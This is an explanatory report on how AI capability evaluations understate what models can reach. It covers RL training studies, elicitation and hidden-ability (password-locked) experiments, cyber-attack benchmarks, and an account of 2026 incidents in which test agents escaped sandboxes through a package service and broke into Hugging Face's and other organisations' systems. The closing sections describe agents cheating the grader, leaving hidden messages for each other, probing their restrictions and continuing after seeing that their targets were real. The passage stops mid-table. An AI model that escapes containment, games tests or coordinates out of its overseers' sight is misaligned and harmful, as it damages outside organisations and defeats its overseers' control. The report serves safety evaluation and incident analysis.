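Pessimistic training gives the agent much less guidance once it is outside its data. CQL's penalty, as Nakamoto and colleagues write it, averages over states in the dataset. It lowers the values of unfamiliar actions in those states, but it doesn't act directly on states that the dataset lacks. The network's value estimates for those missing states are extrapolated and may be too high. MOReL, the model-based method described earlier, plans as if every unknown step led to a dead end, but that dead end exists only in its model and doesn't stop the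 robot in the real world.

Joined routes are especially prone to these errors because no recorded episode shows that the agent can get from the end of one segment to the start of the next. *ASTRO* (2025), a method for creating joined trajectories, measures the gap between the planned states and the states the agent actually reaches, and uses it to correct both training and planning. A large gap can mean that a planned route doesn't work, but it also means the agent ended up somewhere the plan didn't include.

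### Using the estimate for a different agent

Designers may also keep using an estimate after replacing the policy that made it true. They might install a faster planner, copy the list of reachable hazards to a new model of robot, or let a person steer by remote control. Π then contains the new controller's policies, and it no longer matters that the old policy stopped at B. If the new planner always advances, it enters D in 72.9% of runs.

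The middle row of the table above shows such a handover. Nakamoto and colleagues trained agents with CQL and then continued with soft actor-critic, which used the same offline data together with new trials but applied no pessimism. The average score fell from 42 to 29. Scores fell to 0 in both large mazes and on one of the kitchen datasets, but rose from the mid-60s to 98 in the two medium-sized mazes. The new learner began with the old values, but without the penalty that had kept the policy near the data, its behaviour changed drastically.

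*Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) tries to make such transfers work. It first re-estimates the values optimistically to suit the online algorithm. This typically overestimates the values of actions outside the data, which can mislead the policy, so the method also keeps the policy close to the best one found so far during online evaluation. The new agent needs this constraint because the old agent's low values don't restrain it.

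### A test with language models

Researchers have studied further training most closely in language models that solve mathematics and programming problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that the base model (the model before this training) couldn't, or only helps it solve more reliably the problems that the base model already solved occasionally.

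The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it for one problem, researchers take n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k samples drawn from the n are all wrong. With two correct answers among ten samples, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Pass@1 shows how reliable the model is, and pass@256 gives an idea of what it can reach at all.

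Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They gave both the same prompts and sampling settings, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 mathematics problems it had not trained on.

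| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Lucky guesses don't explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the base model solved in an easier benchmark, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25.

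Yue and colleagues' own lists contain an exception to this pattern. In one range of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved. Without such exceptions, designers could sample the base model many times and treat the result as an outer estimate of what RLVR could make it do, which would be very useful for safety.

There is a simple reason why RLVR tends to stay within the base model's reach. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt receives an advantage of

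(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt more probable if its reward is above the group's average (a positive advantage) and less probable if it is below. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A solution that the model finds once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of appearing in a group of eight. If the problem comes up 100 times in training and the success rate stays the same, the chance of at least one success is 55%. Whether the model finds the solution during training therefore depends partly on luck and on how long training lasts.

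In 2025, Liu and colleagues published ProRL, a recipe that prolongs the training. It penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, but periodically resets the reference so that the model can keep changing. Liu and colleagues reported that the trained model solved tasks on which the base model had failed in every sample. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that this happened on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, while progress levelled off on others.

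*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL models with much larger budgets, from about 1,000 to 16,000 attempts per question in the main comparisons, and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. Four of its authors also co-wrote the ProRL paper. These are the results for the second version of ProRL.

| Questions | Both models | Only ProRL | Only the base model | Neither |
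|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

ProRL lost the ability to solve 175 questions and gained the ability to solve 48, so it could solve fewer questions overall. In a graph-colouring task, it raised the success rate on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question when they had 2,048 attempts.

The balance of gains and losses is the right figure for someone who wants a more capable model, but for a list of hazards the relevant figure is the number of gains, because losing one hazard doesn't make up for gaining another. Of the 841 questions that the base model never solved, 48 (about 6%) became solvable. The base model may already have been able to solve some of these, since a solution with a probability of 1 in 5,000 has an 81% chance of not appearing in 1,024 attempts.

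Wu and colleagues also explain why both sides can be right. Unless the sampling settings exclude some words, a language model gives every finite answer a probability above zero, so RLVR can't make an impossible answer possible, but it can raise an answer's probability from negligible to noticeable. They define accessible questions as those with a success probability above some ε, which has the same role as δ in the definition of the reachable set. Training therefore adds nothing to the set when δ = 0, but it can move outcomes into the set at any practical δ.

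Work from 2026 mostly confirms that standard RLVR narrows the range on balance, but gives more reasons not to treat this as a limit. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, note that one success in eight attempts implies a pass@256 of almost 1. More training on such a problem can't improve that score, but it can make the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through their training data, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number went from solved to unsolved. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes such losses to rare correct solutions that disappear before training has sampled and reinforced them often enough.

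The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's starting point. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a model still in pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the model first trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32. Small replications can't settle whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 and concludes that RLVR finds essentially no new solutions, but it tested only 30 problems, so the fall represents one problem.

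Language models can also combine steps they know into new ones. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on a puzzle in which it replaces strings of letters with single letters. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The hardest problems needed more steps than the model had room to write, and the base model solved none of the 32 hardest with 1,024 attempts at each. During reinforcement learning, the model began to combine rules, going from "bae" to "a" in one step, and it could then solve such problems within 16 attempts.

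The same thing happened when Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, was trained to simplify logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the starting version rarely solved any in 1,024. Both experiments limited how much the model could write, and a higher limit might have let the starting versions finish by the slow route. An evaluator who used the original limit would still have missed outcomes that the model could reach after training.

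Training can also add outside knowledge, and then the base model's range is no guide to what the trained model can reach. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions had higher pass@k than its base model for every k. Cai and colleagues used very few such solutions. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in many attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

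A model may fail thousands of attempts at a task and still learn it with further training. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, but never showed them how to combine the two. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 150 combined test problems and failed all 9,600. After identical reinforcement learning, two of them still failed every time. The third, a version of Gemma, solved 48% of the problems on the first attempt, averaged over three training runs. Qu later found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and those rare successes gave the training something to reinforce. Gemma had no such successes on the test problems, so an evaluator who wants to know what a model could learn from further training has to sample it on the training problems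 as well.

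## How far do tests of language models understate what the models can do?

Developers test language models before release to decide what safeguards they need. In 2025 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities, but that the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 was below the threshold for the stronger safeguards. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, doubts that the published results justify such conclusions. If Anthropic underestimated Sonnet 4, it may have released a model without the safeguards it needed.

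A test like this estimates a reachable set. The class of policies Π covers everything the model might do with the available prompts, tools and further training. The time limit H becomes a computing budget, usually counted in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The number of attempts limits how small a probability δ the test can detect. The genuine successes form an inner estimate of the set, since a failure shows only that the model didn't reach the outcome under those conditions.

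Even under those conditions, a few failures prove little. By the 95% standard used earlier for clean trials, a model that fails ten independent attempts could still have a success rate as high as 26%.

### Getting more out of the same model

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, computing budget or fine-tuning to bring out the most a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can prompt the model to split up a task, give it a command line or internet access, or generate several answers and pick the best. They can also put the model in a scaffold, a program that guides it through repeated rounds of work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as training with five to twenty times more compute would.

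McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effects of some deliberately simple changes. They raised the token budget, replaced old parts of the record with a summary when the model's working memory filled up, and let the model submit new answers up to 999 times. In half of the runs on the five benchmarks below, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct, or was given a partial score.

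| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
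| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together. On HealthBench, a tester who varied only the budget would have concluded that the model could do no better, yet letting it answer again raised the success rate by 14 points. The gain from answering again counts the best answer in each run, but the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a patient who got the last answer would miss much of the benefit. When assessing a hazard, the best attempt matters if someone can recognise it.

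Feedback can make it easy for a model to tell which attempts succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers raised its score by 25.2 points when it was told whether they were correct and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. Someone breaking into a computer gets similar feedback, because each attempt either gives access or doesn't, but a mistake in a biology laboratory may stay hidden for days.

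McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it solves the task in at least two of five runs, which rules out lucky successes. That standard is sensible for comparing models, but a list of hazards should include anything a model has done even once.

### The computing budget

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular gave recent models 10 to 50 times the usual budget on hacking tasks. As AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports, every doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If g is that number, then over the tested range

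success with budget B ≈ success with budget B₀ + g × log₂(B / B₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles 4.6 times, so g, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 percentage points. With the small budget, ten attempts would all fail 60% of the time, and a tester might then report that the model can't do the task. With the large budget, all ten would fail only 3% of the time.

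About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which is affordable, but the total cost rises quickly when testers run many tasks many times.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. In a test with a fixed token budget, an agent therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, and these often include the most worrying ones.

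The token budget also affects a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given success rate. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the 80% horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a low cap understated both what models could do and how fast they were improving.

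A newer model may fail at some tasks its predecessor could do. AISI found that newer models did worse on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set. Testers who want to know which tasks at least one available model can do have to combine results from several models.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

When elicitation fails to reveal an ability in an ordinary model, researchers can't tell whether the model has it. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) solves this problem by training language models to show a known ability only when the prompt contains a password, then testing whether various techniques can recover that ability.

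Some were ordinary "password-locked" models. Others used a new method, based on circuit-breaking, that made the hidden ability harder to recover. The researchers tried to recover it with prompting, activation steering (changing the model's internal signals while it runs) and fine-tuning.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the new kind's hidden ability. Combining techniques seemed to help. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can use it.

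A tester who could only send prompts would therefore have judged the new models correctly on multiple-choice questions but badly underestimated them on programming. Success on one type of task didn't show that the same technique would work on another. Because the researchers hid the abilities themselves, we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary models have abilities that prompting fails to reveal.

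### How quickly the estimates age

Results from AISI's simulated company network "The Last Ones" show how soon a correct test result can become a poor guide to what models can do. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None finished, and the best run completed 22 steps.

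In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that a new Anthropic model had carried out the first complete attacks. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later version of the same model.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Average steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
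| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | up to 100 million | not stated | 6 of 10 |

No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that every model in the table failed.

The rise from three to six successes could easily be luck. If both versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 37% of the time. There is stronger evidence of a change in the results for "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the earlier version couldn't complete and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had warned in April that the earlier version's failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment,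 because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

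Irregular had published a less alarming result in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. The two findings are compatible because the targets differed. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody responding to alarms, and some Windows security features were off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, a route that AISI had missed even though it built the network.

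The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That floor applies to models with their safeguards disabled, in a network without human defenders, so the results don't show that the public versions could do as well against a well-defended company.

### Tests that run out of difficulty

Some test sets no longer contain tasks hard enough to measure the best models. The longest task in AISI's set of narrow hacking problems takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon.

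METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons for software tasks, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. A reported horizon of "at least 16 hours" is therefore not evidence that a model can't complete a 40-hour task.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe this problem mathematically. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and let y_t be the level that a system has really reached. The estimate ŷ is the highest level at which a test detects the ability. If r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u, the probability that the estimate is no higher than y is

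F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

Suppose r is 1 at every level. When the system is one unit past a danger threshold, the tests have a 63% chance of showing that it has crossed. At three units past, the chance is 95%. On average, the estimate is about one unit too low.

Now suppose there are no tests above level 10. As the system improves from level 10 to 15, the average estimate stays at about 9, so the error grows from one level to six. Repeating the existing tests would make them more sensitive below level 10, but the estimate could never rise above level 10.

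Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is, a possibility that Bova and colleagues exclude by assuming that a system always fails tests above its true level. In July 2026, AISI described models that exploited a test or its environment instead of completing the task as intended, and said that every model it had checked for this behaviour attempted it. Testers therefore need to inspect successes before adding them to an inner estimate. A success that depends on a scoring error is weak evidence of the tested skill, although it may reveal a different hazard.

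### When a test can bound risk

To justify leaving out a guard, developers need an upper limit on the harm that could happen in deployment. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a test might provide one. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a similar but safer task, gets the model to perform as well as it can on that task, and uses the result to set an upper limit on the harm in deployment.

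This works only if the test includes an attacker at least as capable as the real one. A red team (people who try to make the system cause harm) can stand in for human attackers. Redwood Research suggests that 100 full-time contractors might outmatch all the lone terrorists who are likely to try. If the model might hide its abilities, the developer must also replace it with a version that behaves at least as dangerously in the test as the real model would in deployment.

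The resulting bound applies only to a fixed model in a fixed environment. If prompting methods or scaffolds improve, the developer has to test again and must still be able to restrict the model if the new result is worse. Developers lose this ability once they publish a model's weights. Redwood Research points out that no red team can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community.

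Restricting a closed model may also provide only temporary protection. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that prompting misses, but Redwood Research lists conditions for relying on it. A model that underperforms on the final test must also underperform on the training tasks, the training signal must penalise that underperformance, and training must succeed in removing it.

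Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly uses five for training and five for testing. If the model hides its ability on only one task, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set. In that case, training never penalises the hiding, and the final score is too low.

The training signal can also be too weak because people don't know how well the model could do. Agents on one set of AI research tasks checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did. Training such an agent to imitate people could make it perform worse. Reinforcement learning can find better strategies, but only if the model tries them, and a model that was hiding an ability could avoid trying them.

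Developers can test their elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden abilities, as in *The Elicitation Game*. Such tests provide useful evidence, but Redwood Research notes that they cover only abilities the developers already know how to reveal. Whether elicitation works in a particular case remains an empirical question.

### What company reports support

Company reports published in mid-2025 mostly fell well short of this standard. Stein-Perlman argues that the companies often failed to bring out their models' abilities and rarely explained why the results meant that a model was safe.

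His clearest example of poor elicitation is Meta's hacking tests. When other researchers repeated some of them with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised its own score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. On part of another research benchmark, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor at 0.24, but METR had obtained 0.51 from the older model. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for that model was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models, although Anthropic said that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's.

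Testing a model several times on each task often measures risk better than testing it once, because users can try again. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that developers could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. Evaluators use pass@k, which counts a task as passed if any of k attempts succeeds, for the same reason.

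Stein-Perlman also criticizes OpenAI for not explaining which test results would have put its o3 model above the danger threshold, and better scores wouldn't answer that criticism. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biological tests, yet OpenAI concluded that it remained below the threshold. Unless a company states in advance which results would refute its claim that a model can't do something, a reader can't tell whether a test supports that claim.

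Stein-Perlman calls his elicitation examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that large errors occurred, but not how common they were. Meta's argument that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities was bad, but Stein-Perlman says the conclusion was true.

### When "cannot" holds up

Some negative findings remain after better testing. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled an already generous budget on SWE-Bench Pro and gained only 0.3 points. On "The Last Ones", Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before its budget ran out, apparently because it lacked the necessary ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on every attempt at Zero Energy is also informative, because the same test detected the ability in its successors.

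A developer's case that a model can't do a dangerous task is strongest when the model fails at much easier parts of the task, strong elicitation doesn't help, and the score has stopped rising with budget. Failed attempts at the full task aren't enough on their own, because by the rule of three, a hazard with a cost-loss threshold of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 independent failures.

Good scores can also overstate what people could do with a model. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article on cyber defence, warns that artificial test environments give a limited understanding of real-world use. A randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices and models from mid-2025 examined real-world use more directly, and found no significant benefit from the models on its main measure. The trial is better evidence of what novices can do in a laboratory with a model's help than the model's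 score on a biology quiz is.

But a trial of this size can miss a substantial effect. If the groups were equal in size and 20% of the people without a model succeeded, the model would have to raise the success rate to about 41% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial also can't rule out a benefit from later models or for people with more experience.

### When nobody can rule it out

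Given this uncertainty, developers can treat a dangerous ability as present until they have good evidence that it is absent. In terms of the earlier cost-loss rule, they install a guard when a credible upper bound on the probability of harm exceeds c/L, even if their best estimate is lower. After ten failed attempts, for example, the observed success rate is zero but the upper bound is 26%.

OpenAI has taken this approach to hacking abilities. Its Preparedness Framework, which links safeguards to dangerous capabilities, has a High level and a more serious Critical level. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated that model as High for hacking in February as a precaution, which it had not done at any previous launch. On 7 August, less than a month after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for the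 unreleased GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused whatever internal work with the model didn't meet strengthened controls.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the full capabilities. If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have been under lighter controls in August, when OpenAI already had reason to suspect that those controls were inadequate.

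The precaution hinders people who defend networks, who can use the same abilities to find weaknesses before attackers do. The company also needs to say what evidence would rule an ability out. Otherwise, the restriction could stay in place long after it stopped being useful, or disappear when it became commercially inconvenient. The company can apply the rule only to abilities it has thought to ask about.

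## What happened in 2026 when AI agents reached systems thought to be out of their reach?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that language-model agents had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that their developers believed were cut off from the internet. Engineers had judged the internet to be out of reach based on their network design, rather than on a learned function's estimate. The incidents therefore provide no evidence about how pessimistic training or thin data shrink a learned estimate. They can be used to test the argument about guards, because both companies ran the tests without safeguards that they use elsewhere.

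### What OpenAI believed

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran its agents on these tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through OpenAI's internally hosted package service, which fetched packages from outside. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated. OpenAI added in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the sandbox.

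This estimate covered only the package service's intended uses, so it was an inner estimate. For an outer estimate, the engineers would have had to assume that an agent could misuse any service it could contact. The package service could reach the internet, so on that assumption the agents could too. Anyone could have concluded this from the network plan without knowing of any flaw in the software.

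OpenAI's technical report lists unauthorised outbound connections among the risks that the network controls were meant to address, and on 9 July those controls stopped an agent that tried to connect directly. But there was too little protection against what an agent might do after getting past them.

### Which guards were missing

In its public products, OpenAI uses classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, system prompts that encourage the model to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. The ExploitGym agents had none of these safeguards. OpenAI also used monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these evaluations.

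OpenAI says it switched off the production safeguards to measure how well the model could hack, because a classifier that blocks hacking also hides that ability. The decision depended on isolation, which was supposed to make the test safe, but OpenAI doesn't claim that isolation was why it removed the safeguards.

The measurement argument doesn't explain why the monitors were missing, since a monitor that only reports to staff doesn't change the score. OpenAI explained that its monitoring had historically focused on internal coding rather than research workloads.

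After the incident, OpenAI tested what the missing safeguards would have done. With the production prompt and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. The current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and some are preliminary. The company had also improved its monitors with hindsight, so a monitor installed in early July might have done worse.

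In the formula from *Probing the Improbable*, let A be the claim that the isolation holds and X an attack on an outside company. Removing the safeguards raises P(X | not A), the chance of an attack once the isolation has failed. If that chance rises a hundredfold, the isolation has to be a hundred times less likely to fail to keep the overall risk the same.

Safeguards that reduce attacks a hundredfold may still be inadequate when there are many runs. If half of all runs would attack something without the safeguards, about five in every thousand would still do so with them.

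### What the agents reached

On 8 July, agents found an unforeseen route to the internet through the package service. Some of them were stuck on tasks that may have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers.

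Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym.

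None of this raised their scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden string by cheating. They kept looking for the proper solution because they had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found the string, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not.

The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for each other on the package service. This made the reachable set larger than any one agent's. A clean test record is much less reassuring when agents keep their progress, as in the milestone example of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, and the messages let agents keep each other's progress too. An analyst who assessed one agent in one sandbox would have used too small a policy class Π.

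The agents also had a large H. OpenAI gave some of them far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, and the more they used, the more likely they were to join the message board.

### The earlier warnings

On 8 May, an agent in training was given a task that depended on files it couldn't open. It tried to get online through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the package service asking for a missing file. OpenAI then had three chances to notice the problem before the attack.

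| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
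| 5 July | The package service had crashed under heavy agent traffic, and responders found that it was compromised at administrator level | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known route |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, summarises this as OpenAI seeing models escape in late May and letting the evaluation run. That merges two events a month apart, but separating them doesn't make OpenAI look much better. By 27 June the responders knew that agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. They let the run continue despite this evidence against the estimate of what the agents could reach.

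The repair in July blocked one route to the internet but did not keep agents off it. OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online early on 6 July and resumed its hacking evaluations the next day. Less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again through a different weakness.

The delay may also have made the agents more dangerous, because OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. Some training tasks rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions, and OpenAI found that agents probed their restrictions more often over the course of one of the model's training runs.

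### Who noticed

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts, but didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym. A separate attack had triggered the alert, in which agents were taking over part of OpenAI's research network. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

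OpenAI linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face nine days after the first breach and 55 days after agents first got online through the package service. OpenAI's alarms eventually detected agents attacking its own systems, but the company had not detected the attack on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face's monitoring had been weaker, that attack might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### What OpenAI changed

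OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, removed the package service from its research environment, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the research model. It is now putting two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk agents. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

It also changed the rule for stopping a run. When a severe alert comes in, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have been expected to pause it if they were unsure.

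A later episode suggests this may not be working fully. According to IBTimes UK, California's Attorney General alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, detection was much faster than in July, but stopping the run still took too long.

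### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The test environments, which Anthropic ran with the security company Irregular, were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had believed the environments were offline, and Irregular did not know about the connection either.

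Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that normally prevent misuse. It says these safeguards would have blocked what the models did. Anthropic connects switching them off to the estimate of what the models could reach more directly than OpenAI does, saying that testing without them is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

Three models reached three organisations:

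| Model | What it reached | What it did on seeing signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data | Continued in all four runs |
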